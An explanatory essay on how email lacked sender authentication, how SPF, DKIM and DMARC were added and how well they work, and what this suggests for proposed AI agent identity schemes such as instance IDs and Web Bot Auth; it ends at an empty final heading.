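# Email's late sender authentication as a precedent for AI agent identity

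## Why did email carry no proof of who sent a message?

Email spread around the world without any way for recipients to check who had sent a message. Engineers added such checks decades later, when forged and unwanted mail was already widespread. Some writers on AI governance draw a lesson from this for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions for a user or organisation, such as browsing, buying or sending messages. Agents are still fairly new, and these writers argue that the internet should get a way to identify them now, before everyone depends on infrastructure that can't.

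That argument leans on a story about why email lacked the checks, and the usual version of the story is partly wrong.

### One forged message, command by command

Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) defined the version that became the internet's standard, and a modern server will still accept mail from a machine that follows the rules from that period.

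Suppose a forger wants Jones, who has a mailbox at a university, to believe that a bank has written. The forger connects a computer to the university's mail server and sends this:

```
HELO mail.bank.example
MAIL FROM:<alerts@bank.example>
RCPT TO:<jones@university.example>
DATA
From: Example Bank <security@bank.example>
To: jones@university.example
Subject: Your account

Please reply with your account number.
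.
QUIT
```

The HELO line is a greeting, which Postel explained as meaning "Hello, I am <domain>". He wrote that this opening exchange was meant to ensure that hosts (the computers on the network) were talking to the hosts they thought they were. But the receiving server gets only a name, which the sending machine chooses.

MAIL FROM supplies the envelope sender, which is the return address for failure notices. The server answers "250 OK", which means only that it is willing to continue. If this message bounces, the notice goes to the bank, even though the bank didn't send the message.

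RCPT TO names the recipient, and the server does check this address. If Jones has no mailbox there, the server replies with a 550 error. It needs a record of its own users to deliver their mail, but it can do so without any information about the sender, alerts@bank.example.

After DATA, the server treats everything as message text until it reaches a line holding a single period. That text includes the "From:" line, which holds the visible From address, the one Jones's mail program will show. SMTP treats this line the same way as the sentence asking for an account number. Klensin (2008) states in *SMTP*, a later revision of the standard, that the addresses in the envelope and the header have no inherent relationship. So the forger could instead put a throwaway address in MAIL FROM and keep the bank's address on the "From:" line, and Jones would normally see only the bank's address.

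A forged message does leave traces in its header that an expert might spot. Each server that accepts the message adds a line recording which host handed it over, and the last server also records the envelope sender. Klensin called SMTP mail "inherently insecure" and thought that fooling an expert was somewhat harder than fooling a naive reader, but not hard enough to deter someone determined and knowledgeable.

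Servers today are stricter with unknown machines. *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026), a draft in the final stage before publication, allows a server to refuse all mail from a machine whose greeting name does not match its network address in the DNS. The DNS, or Domain Name System, is the public directory where the holder of a domain such as bank.example publishes records about it. SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the sender checks that came later, use the same directory.

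### The designers had thought about forgery

Trust only partly explains why email carried no proof of who sent a message. *Real or Fake?*, a guide to email spoofing from the security firm TrustedSec, gives the usual explanation, that the designers of SMTP assumed every computer sending mail could be trusted to give accurate sender information. But engineers on the ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, had been discussing forged mail in writing for nine years before Postel's 1982 standard.

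In June 1973 White (1973), in *A Proposed Mail Protocol*, gave each user a password, called an ID, which a receiving server could demand in order to protect itself "against forgery, misrepresentation, etc." The following month Crocker and Postel (1973), in *Thoughts on the Mail Protocol Proposed in RFC 524*, raised an obvious difficulty. How could a machine at UCLA know White's ID? White had no account there, and certainly ought to be able to send mail there anyway. (This is the same Postel who later wrote SMTP.)

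*Response to Critiques of the Proposed Mail Protocol* (White, 1973) describes a way to verify a message's author. The server at UCLA checks with a central verification service that the name and ID it has received match. The Network Information Center, which kept the ARPANET's directories, would run such a service. White explained that the check was meant to stop him, for example, from writing a message and claiming that it was written by Larry Roberts, who ran the government office that paid for the network. Checking would be optional, so servers could ignore the IDs, but no one implemented the protocol.

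In *On the Problem of Signature Authentication for Network Mail*, Thomas (1974) asked how a recipient can be certain that the name in the "FROM" field is authentic. Thomas rejected passwords between hosts because they would have to be stored in the sending program, where they could leak, and after a leak both ends would have to change them at once. Truly secure mail would also need a password for each pair of hosts, which Thomas counted as N×N for a network of N hosts, or 10,000 for a network of a hundred.

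Thomas's alternative relied on the connection. A receiving machine could reliably tell which host, and which numbered socket on that host, a connection came from. Each host would reserve one socket for its official mail program and keep ordinary users off it. The receiving machine would mark mail from that socket as authentic, and would either leave other mail unmarked or refuse it. The mark meant only that the sending host had identified its own user, so it was only as reliable as that host's login procedures. Thomas planned an experiment on TENEX, an operating system in use on the network. The idea closely resembles SPF, which lists the servers allowed to send mail for a domain. A contributor to the SPF mailing list came across the note three decades later and posted it there as *Back to the future (email path authentication in 1975)* (spf-discuss, 2005).

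In *Message Transmission Protocol*, Myer and Henderson (1975) defined a header field named AUTHENTICATION, which recorded which sender fields had passed a check and which operating system had checked them. They expected that later systems might also verify that the person named in FROM had authorized the person named in SENDER to act on their behalf.

By 1982 some of this thinking had reached an official standard. The RFC Editor's *Standard for the Format of ARPA Internet Text Messages* (1982), issued in the same month as SMTP, called for the From field to default to "a single, authenticated machine address" for the person, system or process that entered the message. For mail that software sends on its own, it strongly recommended naming the responsible human in the Sender field, because "computer programs cannot be held accountable for their behavior". But SMTP, the other half of the 1982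 email standard, had no means of carrying proof that the sender had been authenticated.

### Documented reasons and later guesses

Postel's standard gives no reason for the omission and does not discuss forgery. It opens with the aim of transferring mail "reliably and efficiently". The reasons have to come from the documents around it, and some of those reasons have much better support than others.

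The best-documented reason is that the designers wanted hosts to accept mail from strangers with as few formalities as possible. Crocker and Postel accepted that a host might require a login before taking mail, but wanted the protocol to show a "negative attitude" towards the practice, and White agreed. Logins were mainly for billing, and White distinguished them from proof of identity, but the opposition to them still reflects this preference. Another documented reason is the administrative burden of passwords, which Thomas described.

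Early email also relied on hosts to identify senders, so trust is part of the explanation. In the 1970s and early 1980s, a typical user logged in to a large shared computer, and its managers decided what its mail program could do. Thomas expected recipients to judge for themselves how careful each host was, and noted that security-minded ARPANET users already did so. That works for a few dozen institutions that know each other. It stopped working once people sent mail from personal computers, because someone who controls the whole machine can make it confirm any sender name. Klensin recounts that none of those machines could satisfy the assumptions behind the 1982 idea of an authenticated address.

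Mismatched addresses also had a real use. Postel allowed the return path to differ from the sender's mailbox, for instance so that error reports could go to a special address. As late as 2008, Klensin called efforts to stop users from entering other people's addresses "largely misguided", because they interfere when an assistant sends mail for a manager or when replies should go to another address.

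Relaying is a more speculative explanation. Postel called the ability to relay mail between different networks an important feature of SMTP. A message might pass through several machines, and the last server would connect only with the one before it, so a check like Thomas's would have verified the relay but not the author. This explanation fits the technical facts well, but nobody in 1982 wrote that relaying was why SMTP had no check.

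SMTP's designers probably could not have included digital signatures in 1982, though whether they considered it is unknown. A digital signature is a value that a sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The signature travels with the message, so it remains valid through relays, and it removes the need for a password for each pair of hosts. The idea predates SMTP. *On Digital Signatures* (Saltzer, 1977) explained Diffie and Hellman's recent proposal for authenticating messages without any private agreement beforehand, and set out its limitations. But email lacked a dependable way to learn whose key was whose. Domains were still, in Postel's words, "a recently introduced concept", and the public directory that now holds mail servers' keys was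 not yet running. Even in January 1988, *Privacy enhancement for Internet electronic mail* (Linn) specified encryption and authentication for messages but left the detailed handling of keys to a later document.

People raised the lack of sender checks in email in 1973, when the network was tiny and easy to change. They proposed workable schemes, but these did not become part of how email was delivered. This complicates the lesson for AI agents, because raising the problem early was not enough to get it fixed.

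### How unwanted mail grew

Postel (1975) noted in *On the Junk Mail Problem* that an ARPANET host could not selectively refuse messages. He was concerned that a malfunctioning machine could flood other hosts. Advertising arrived in May 1978, when Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at Digital Equipment Corporation, announced a new line of computers to several hundred ARPANET users.

Spam became an industry in the 1990s, helped by open relays, which are mail servers that pass on messages from anyone to anyone. This was normal on a cooperative network. A spammer could send a relay one copy of a message with a long list of recipients. The relay delivered it to all of them, and the message reached their servers from the relay's address instead of the spammer's. The Internet Mail Consortium, an industry group, found that 55 percent of mail servers were open relays in 1998. By 2002 the figure was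 below 1 percent, because administrators had stopped their servers from relaying strangers' mail and many sites had begun refusing mail from the relays that stayed open.

Spam kept growing anyway. When the United States Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003, it cited estimates that unsolicited commercial mail made up over half of all email, up from 7 percent in 2001. Spammers had found another way to send mail, using botnets, which are networks of home and office computers that criminals infect and control remotely. Each infected machine sends a modest amount of mail from its own address, so blocking any one of them achieves little. The servers that control the botnets were more vulnerable. In November 2008 internet carriers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several large botnets, and security firms saw worldwide spam fall by half or more within days,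 though it recovered over the following months. The security company Kaspersky put spam at about 47 percent of email in 2024. These percentages come from different organisations measuring different streams of mail, so they show the rough scale of spam but don't allow close comparisons between years.

### Spam and spoofing are different problems

Spam is unsolicited bulk mail, while spoofing is sending mail under someone else's address or name. People often confuse the two because spammers have frequently forged their addresses, but either can happen without the other. Thuerk's 1978 advertisement was spam, but it went out under his own name. A single email that forges a chief executive's name to ask an accountant to pay an invoice is spoofing but not spam.

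Authentication means checking that a party is who it claims to be. If the university's server had been able to authenticate bank.example, it could have caught the message to Jones. But a spammer who registers a domain and sends mail from it passes the same check, because the mail does come from that domain. To reject that mail, a receiver needs reputation, a judgment of an identified party based on its past conduct. Authentication helps indirectly by letting receivers link a bad record to a domain, at least until the spammer registers another one.

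Authorization is another separate matter. It establishes what an identified party is allowed to do. Email has little need of it because senders usually want only to deliver a message. But when an AI agent tries to change a booking on an airline's website, the airline may want to know which company runs the agent, whether that company's agents have caused trouble before, and whether the passenger told this agent to spend money on a new ticket. Even perfect sender authentication, which email lacked in 1982, would establish only who runs the agent.

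## How were sender checks added to email, and how well do they work?

The forged message to Jones got through because the university's server had nothing to check the name bank.example against. With SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the bank publishes a record for each in the DNS, and the receiving server looks up that record when a message arrives.

### A list of permitted servers

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the bank lists the servers that may send its mail:

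```
bank.example.  TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 include:_spf.mailer.example -all"
```

This record permits one server by its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the network. The "include" term adds every server on a list kept by mailer.example, a company that sends the bank's newsletters. The final "-all" means mail from any other server fails the check.

When the forger connects, the university's server takes the domain from the MAIL FROM line, fetches the bank's record and looks for the forger's IP address in it. The address isn't there, so the message fails SPF.

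But the forger can easily get around SPF by registering throwaway.example, publishing an SPF record that permits the forger's own machine, and putting an address at that domain in MAIL FROM. The message passes SPF, and Jones still sees security@bank.example because SPF doesn't check the "From:" line.

SPF also fails some legitimate mail. If Jones has an old alumni address that forwards to the university, a message the bank sends to that address reaches the university from the alumni server, which the bank never listed.

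### A signature on the message

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) uses a digital signature. The bank keeps a secret key on its mail server and publishes the matching public key:

```
s1._domainkey.bank.example.  TXT  "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBgkq..."
```

It then adds a field like this to the header of each message it sends:

```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=bank.example; s=s1;
  h=From:To:Subject; bh=q7Rk2...; b=Xe41v...
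```

The value after "bh" is a hash of the message body, a short string that changes if anyone alters the text. The bank's server signs the header fields listed after "h", together with the DKIM-Signature field itself, and puts the signature after "b". Because the DKIM-Signature field contains the hash, the signature also protects the body.

The university's server uses the "d" and "s" values to find the public key. It then recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the message passes DKIM. Forwarding a message unchanged doesn't break the signature, but a mailing list that adds a tag to the subject line or a footer to the text usually does.

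The forger can't sign as bank.example, but can send the message unsigned. With DKIM alone, the university can't know that the bank signs all its mail, so a missing signature proves little. The forger can also sign as throwaway.example, which produces a valid signature for a domain that Jones never sees. A message can therefore pass both SPF and DKIM with a forged From address, as Chen, Paxson and Jiang point out in *Composition Kills* (2020).

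### Matching the visible address

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) ties the other two checks to the address that Jones sees. The bank publishes a third record:

```
_dmarc.bank.example.  TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:dmarc@bank.example"
```

The university's server takes the domain from the visible From address and fetches this record. It then tests for alignment, which means that a domain authenticated by SPF or DKIM matches the domain in the visible From address. A message passes DMARC if either of these is true:

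- It passes SPF, and the MAIL FROM domain aligns with the From domain.
- It has a valid DKIM signature, and the signing domain aligns with the From domain.

Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical. Relaxed alignment, the default, requires only that they belong to the same organizational domain, which is the highest name under one organisation's control. A signature from news.bank.example aligns with bank.example under the relaxed rule. The current specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), reports that nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient.

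The forger's message passed SPF and DKIM for throwaway.example, which doesn't align with bank.example, so it fails DMARC. With "p=reject", the bank asks receivers to refuse such mail. It could instead publish "p=quarantine" to ask them to treat the mail as suspicious, or "p=none" to express no preference. Receivers send regular summaries of the mail they have seen using the bank's domain to the "rua" address, which help the bank find its own mail that fails the checks, such as newsletters sent by a contractor the bank forgot to list.

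| Message arriving at the university | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery with the bank's address in both places | Fail | No signature | Fail |
| Forgery sent and signed through throwaway.example | Pass for throwaway.example | Pass for throwaway.example | Fail |
| Genuine bank message, forwarded from an alumni address | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Bank employee's post to a mailing list that edits the subject | Pass for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |
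| Message from bank-alerts.example, which the forger owns | Pass | Pass | Pass |

### Two decades of standards

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Developers introduce SPF |
| September 2004 | The first attempt at a single standard collapses |
| 2006 | SPF appears as an experimental specification |
| 2007 | DKIM becomes a proposed standard |
| 2009 | ADSP adds a policy record to DKIM |
| January 2012 | Large mail companies release a draft of DMARC |
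| 2013 | ADSP is officially historic |
| April 2014 | SPF becomes a proposed standard; Yahoo and AOL adopt "p=reject" |
| March 2015 | DMARC appears as an informational document |
| 2024 | Google and Yahoo require DMARC records from bulk senders |
| 2025 | Microsoft introduces similar rules |
| May 2026 | DMARC becomes a proposed standard |

The 2004 attempt took place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its MARID (MTA Authorization Records in DNS) working group had to choose among several designs. SPF checked the envelope sender, while Microsoft's Sender ID checked an address from the message header. The IETF shut the group down on 22 September 2004, explaining in *MARID to close* (2004) that participants had disagreed from the outset about what the DNS record should contain and how receivers should check it.

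Licensing made agreement harder. *Authentication Standards Continue to Vex Security Pros* (eWeek) reported that many open-source developers objected to Microsoft's terms for Sender ID, and the Apache Software Foundation, a major open-source organisation, rejected them. *IETF Shutters E-Mail Working Group* (InternetNews) reported that AOL, which had been Sender ID's biggest outside supporter, had just withdrawn its support to work on SPF. Hardie (2004), an IETF director responsible for the working group, concluded that the group's energy "would be better spent on gathering deployment experience". Some deployment experience already existed, since an estimated half a million domains had published SPF records by then.

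Author Domain Signing Practices (ADSP) was meant to solve DKIM's problem with unsigned mail by letting a domain announce that it signed everything and ask receivers to discard the rest. Almost nobody used it. ADSP depended on DKIM alone, so messages looked forged if a mailing list altered them. DMARC accepts either SPF or DKIM, and it provides reports that show domain owners how a strict policy would affect their mail before they adopt one. Both differences probably helped DMARC succeed.

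### Why the repair was slow

Senders and receivers each had reason to wait for the other to act. Publishing these records did little for a sender until receivers acted on them. If the bank had published an SPF record in 2005 and the university had ignored it, Jones would still have received the forgery. But the university couldn't refuse unauthenticated mail, because that included much of the mail its users wanted.

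Adoption grew slowly as a result. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, compared surveys of the million most popular websites. Between 2014 and 2023, the share with an SPF record rose from about 37 percent to 60 percent, and the share with a DMARC record rose from 0.5 percent to 23 percent. The surveys used different rankings of websites, so these figures show only a rough trend.

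Strict enforcement is also a lot of work for the sender. A large company may send mail through its own servers, a payroll provider, a ticketing system and several marketing firms, and it has to set up each of them correctly before asking receivers to reject mail that fails the checks. Herr and Levine warn that this can take many months of reading reports.

Enforcement could get people removed from a mailing list because of a policy set by another subscriber's email provider. Spammers were forging Yahoo users' addresses, so in April 2014 Yahoo switched to "p=reject", and AOL followed within days. When a Yahoo user then posted to a mailing list that altered messages, other subscribers' servers could refuse the copy. As Herr and Levine explain, list software may take these refusals as a sign that a subscriber's address no longer works and unsubscribe that person.

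List operators responded by changing the "From:" line, for example by replacing the author's address with the list's own. The message then passes DMARC, but the author's real address no longer appears in the field that DMARC is meant to protect. Herr and Levine call such workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established. They write in their specification that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish "p=reject", and that receivers must not refuse mail solely because of that policy, though they doubt that this advice will change much.

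Engineers have sought a better solution for over a decade. The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), published in 2019, lets a forwarder record and sign the results of its authentication checks on an incoming message. ARC was never widely used, and the IETF draft *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* proposes retiring it in favour of a successor to DKIM.

That successor, DKIM2, is still a draft. The 1 November 2026 version of *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) describes a chain of signatures, one for each system that handles the message. A mailing list that adds a footer must also add instructions for removing it, so that the university's server can recover the earlier version and check the bank's original signature. Each signature also records the envelope addresses for that step, which helps receivers detect replays, in which someone resends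 a validly signed message to thousands of other people. DKIM2 requires forwarders to adopt new software, so it could face the same waiting problem as SPF did.

### Large providers forced the issue

Google and Yahoo broke the deadlock in 2024, when they began requiring bulk senders to publish a DMARC record to reach their users. Microsoft introduced similar requirements in 2025. A retailer that wants to reach customers on Gmail can't easily ignore Google's rules, but the large receivers' power also leaves small senders dependent on a few companies' decisions.

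The rules increased adoption. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the 1.8 million most popular domains. The share with a valid DMARC record rose from 29.1 percent in 2023 to 52.1 percent in early 2026. But 29.2 percent of all the domains used "p=none", and only 22.9 percent asked receivers to quarantine or reject mail that failed.

Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found much the same in the top million domains. On 18 July 2026, 458,467 of them had a DMARC record, and 46.9 percent of those fully enforced it, a slightly smaller share than a month earlier. The most common record, which 58,064 domains published, was "v=DMARC1; p=none;". It has no reporting address, so the owners don't receive the summaries that would help them move to enforcement. Berezin argues that Google and Yahoo required only a record, and that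 many domain owners stopped there.

EasyDMARC sells DMARC services and has a commercial reason to emphasise the gap, but Berezin's figures come from a separate scan of public DNS data and agree closely. The choice of domains matters much more:

- Among the 1,000 most popular sites, 83.4 percent of those with a DMARC record enforce it, according to Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026). At ranks 90,000 to 100,000 the figure is 57.4 percent.
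- In a sample of 73.3 million domains, which DMARCguard cites in *DMARC Enforcement Gap* (2026), only 14.9 percent have a record at all, and 2.5 percent use "p=reject". Many of these domains may never send mail, but a forger can still use their names.
- Of 129 French maritime organisations, 60 percent had no enforced policy in March 2026, as *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) reports.

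Counting messages instead of domains gives a more favourable picture, because a few large senders send much of the world's mail. DMARCguard also cites data from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, showing that about 89 percent of the messages it processed in early 2026 passed DMARC. None of these figures measure how many forged messages still reach people's inboxes. Under Herr and Levine's advice, "p=none" may be a sensible choice rather than negligence for a university whose staff post to mailing lists.

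### Records that permit too much

A domain with an SPF record may still be easy to forge. Czybik and colleagues checked 12.8 million domains between January and May 2023 and found that 56.5 percent had an SPF record and that 2.9 percent of those records contained errors. Some owners had typed "ipv4" instead of the required "ip4", and others had included their own record inside itself, creating a loop. The researchers emailed 111,951 warnings to domain operators, and two weeks later 3.3 percent of the errors were gone.

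SPF records that permitted too many addresses were much more common than broken ones. About a third of the domains with SPF permitted more than 100,000 IP addresses to send their mail, usually because the owner had included a provider's entire list. Microsoft's list covered 491,520 addresses, and nearly 2.5 million domains included it. These totals somewhat exaggerate the danger, since listing a provider's servers doesn't mean a stranger can send mail from most of them.

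To test whether a forger could exploit such records, Czybik and colleagues rented web space from five hosting companies for about 30 euros in total. They tried to send themselves mail in the name of other domains whose SPF records permitted those companies' servers. This worked at four of the five companies and produced valid SPF results for 26,095 domains, including those of banks, political parties and health insurers. Five companies are too few to estimate how common the weakness is, but the attack was cheap and needed no break-in. It would also get past DMARC, because a forger who can pass SPF as a bank can put the bank's domain in both MAIL FROM and the "From:" line.

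Herr and Levine attribute many of these broad records to years of lax enforcement. During those years, receivers rarely acted on SPF failures, and a domain owner risked little by permitting too many servers but could lose mail by permitting too few. The group revising DMARC discussed dropping SPF from it but could not agree.

### Programs that disagree about the same message

Chen and colleagues looked for attacks that work even when the domain owner has configured everything correctly. Several programs, often written by different developers, handle an incoming message, and they can interpret an odd message differently. The researchers tested 10 email providers and 19 mail programs, including web interfaces, and found 18 types of attack. Every provider and mail program was vulnerable to at least some of them.

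In one attack, the sender gives attack.example as its name in the HELO greeting and uses a MAIL FROM address at nothing.bank.example, a subdomain that doesn't exist. The SPF program finds no record for the subdomain, so it checks attack.example instead and returns a pass. The DMARC program then applies that pass to nothing.bank.example, which aligns with bank.example. Each step seems reasonable on its own, but the combination lets a forged message pass DMARC. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), the 2026 revision of DMARC no longer uses the HELO name.

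Other attacks exploited the difference between what a server checks and what a person sees. In an attack on Outlook.com, the researchers added an invisible character to the end of the domain in the From address. The server treated this as a different domain with no DMARC policy, but the web page still displayed the original name.

Google fixed two of the attacks immediately and was looking into others, but Microsoft dismissed the report because the attacks depended on deceiving users. The results are for software from 2020, so they don't establish how many of these weaknesses remain. They illustrate a drawback of adding authentication in layers, since every program in the chain has to identify the same sender.

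### Authenticated mail can still be spam

A forger who gives up on bank.example can register bank-alerts.example, publish all three records correctly and send Jones the same request for an account number. The message passes SPF and DKIM, and because the domains align, it also passes DMARC. The checks are working correctly, as they are when a spammer sends mail from its own domain. Herr and Levine state that a DMARC pass doesn't mean a message is safe or wanted.

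The forger may not need a convincing domain, because some mail programs show only the display name in the "From:" line and not the address. A message that displays "Example Bank" but uses an unrelated address passes DMARC if the address belongs to the sender's own domain. Herr and Levine describe this deception as increasingly common and treat it as outside DMARC's scope.

DMARC also authenticates only the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. If someone steals a bank employee's password and sends mail through the bank's own server, the server signs it as usual. With DMARC, the university can confirm that the message came from bank.example, but not who wrote it or whether the bank wanted it sent.

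## How would current proposals identify an AI agent?

A website may need to know more about an AI agent than which domain its requests come from. Two people can use the same company's assistant, and a malicious web page may have hijacked only one person's copy. Researchers have proposed identifying each running copy of an agent and linking it to someone accountable for it. Companies have started with a simpler method, using a signature to show which domain an agent's requests come from.

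### An ID for each running copy

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one user's chat session. If Jones and a colleague use the same assistant, they have separate instances, and Jones gets another by starting a new chat. Instances of one system can behave very differently, depending on their instructions and on whether an attacker has taken control of them.

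The ID contains a unique identifier for the instance and a set of attributes, which can be any information about the instance that others might find useful. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes: a system card, in which the developer describes the system and its test results; a database of incidents involving the system; and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

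Those last links matter when an agent delegates work to other agents. Suppose a scammer tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent creates a sub-agent for each call. If the telephone company records the sub-agents' IDs, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. But the scammer could avoid IDs by running the agents on a private computer or using a company that doesn't issue them. The telephone company would have to refuse agents without IDs to prevent this.

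An ID is only useful if the recipient can trust it. Chan and colleagues list four necessary conditions:

- The ID arrives exactly as its author created it.
- The claimed author, such as the company running the agent, really did create it.
- The ID belongs to the instance that presents it.
- The recipient trusts the author.

An attacker can break any of the first three. Tampering means changing an ID on its way to the recipient. ID spoofing means making up an ID and attributing it to another issuer, much as the forger did with the bank's address. Instance spoofing means attaching a genuine ID to an agent it doesn't belong to.

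Encrypting the connection protects against tampering, and a digital signature from the author protects against ID spoofing. Neither is enough to stop instance spoofing, because a copied ID still has a valid signature. To address this, Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to each of the agent's outputs, and point to C2PA, a standard for attaching information about origin to images and other content.

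They leave the fourth condition aside. They also point out that a verified ID can contain wrong information. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, so an ID could have led to an authentic but outdated document.

### Linking the agent to someone responsible

An ID doesn't have to reveal who is behind an agent, so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats agent IDs as one of three related tools, alongside identity binding and certification.

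Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or organisation. Someone first checks that party's identity and then connects it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name from the public and release it for a legal claim, as internet providers sometimes release customers' details in criminal investigations.

Certification provides assurances about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how it handles sensitive information or how much it may do without human approval. These claims are only as reliable as the checks behind them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. They cite evidence that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one.

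The agent ID can present the certificates together with any identity bound to the agent. These are still research proposals. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and thought services should still admit agents without IDs.

### Buying a ticket with Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard that lets automated clients sign their web requests. Websites have usually recognised such clients by their IP addresses and by the User-Agent string, text that names the program. The sender chooses that text, as it chooses the name in SMTP's HELO greeting. IP addresses are harder to fake, but a cloud company's customers may share them or use different ones over time.

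The current draft is Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

Suppose Jones asks an agent to buy a ticket to Oslo for no more than $300. The agent's operator, the company that runs it, owns the domain helper.example. The operator has already created a secret key and published the matching public key in a directory on its website:

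```
https://helper.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
```

To buy the ticket, the agent sends the airline a request that includes three header fields for Web Bot Auth:

```
POST /bookings HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://helper.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=1796470000; expires=1796470060;
  keyid="Qm8tR..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
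Signature: sig=:k3Vd9...:
```

Signature-Agent gives the location of the operator's keys. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires and which key to use. The Signature field contains the signature.

The airline's server then takes these steps:

1. It fetches the key directory from helper.example over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
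2. It finds the public key that matches "keyid".
3. It checks the signature and the expiry time.

If the checks succeed, the airline knows that someone holding a key published by helper.example signed the request. If the directory is unreachable and the airline has no copy of the key, it can't tell whether the signature is valid. Meunier and Major advise treating such requests as unverified, which is different from treating their signatures as invalid.

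The airline's software also has to record where it found each key. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key at attacker.example and send one request that correctly names that domain, so that the airline stores the key. The attacker could then sign another request with the same key but put helper.example in the Signature-Agent field. Software that looked up the key by "keyid" alone would accept the signature and attribute the request to helper.example. The operator of helper.example would have no way to notice, because the airline would never contact its directory.

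### What the signature covers, and for how long

"@authority" in the example is the name of the website receiving the request, here airline.example. The signature covers that name and the Signature-Agent field, but not the flight, the passenger or the price. Until the signature expires, anyone with a copy could attach it to a different request to the same airline.

The operator can narrow this by signing more of the request. To protect the booking details, it would have to include a hash of the request's body and sign that hash, as DKIM does for email. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, but leaving it out seems unwise for a purchase.

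A short expiry time also helps. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for companies that run bots, advises that a minute is often enough. The example above uses a minute.

Expiry helps less if someone steals the secret key, because the thief can keep making new signatures. The protocol has no revocation mechanism to tell every website that a key is no longer valid. The operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait for websites to refresh their copies. With the one-day storage period in Meunier and Major's example, an airline could keep accepting the stolen key until the next day.

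### Comparison with DKIM

Web Bot Auth closely resembles DKIM. In both, the signer publishes a public key under its own domain, and the receiver can check a signature without having dealt with that signer before.

| | DKIM | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|
| What is identified | The domain that signed the message | The web address where the signer publishes its keys, normally on the operator's domain |
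| Where the public key lives | The signing domain's DNS | A directory on the operator's website |
| What the signature must cover | The From field and the message body | The receiving website's name and the key location |
| Unsigned traffic | The receiver decides | The website decides |
| Policy for failures | None in DKIM; DMARC adds one | None |
| User's permission shown | No | No |

Because the signatures cover different things, they can be misused in different ways. A DKIM-signed message can be replayed to new recipients because the signature doesn't limit where the message goes. A Web Bot Auth signature made for one airline won't work at another, but without the optional protections it can be reused to authenticate a different booking at the same airline.

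Copying DMARC would be harder. Helper.example could publish a policy saying that its agents sign every request and asking websites to refuse unsigned requests made in its name. But websites might not know when to look up that policy. The university can find the DMARC policy for an email from the domain in its From address, while an unsigned web request doesn't have to name the sender's domain. Even if an impostor copied the operator's User-Agent string, websites would need an agreed way to map that string to helper.example before they could find its policy.

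In Meunier and Major's view, a website cannot tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, a program or someone trying to hide. Each website can choose whether to ask for a signature and refuse requests without one.

### Status and adoption

Companies began using Web Bot Auth well before it had any official standing. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025 and began accepting signatures from bots that July. The IETF approved a working group in October 2025, and the group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the document, which is still a draft and whose details can change.

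Several large companies now sign at least some of their agents' requests:

- Google signs some requests from its Google-Agent under the name agent.bot.goog. In Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, the company advises websites to keep checking IP addresses and other existing signals as well.
- OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, and Amazon signs browser traffic from its Bedrock AgentCore service, as Rijo reports. Amazon uses one key for the service and plans to add separate keys for customers.
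- Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, without an announcement. The bot-detection company DataDome found the signatures, but few requests carried them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*.

Visa and Mastercard have also built systems for payments by agents on the same foundation.

Cloudflare checks signatures for the many websites that use its network. Meunier and Major designed the protocol so that an agent and a website need no earlier relationship, but Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directories before it treats their bots as verified.

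Changes to the draft have already led to conflicting instructions from Google and Cloudflare. The September version requires operators to put a label before the address in the Signature-Agent field, as in the ticket example, and Google's instructions use this form. According to Cloudflare's guide as of June 2026, Cloudflare would reject the labelled form and accept only the older one. Cloudflare may have changed this since, but an operator following both sets of instructions at that time would have had to send different headers to different websites.

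### What the airline still doesn't know

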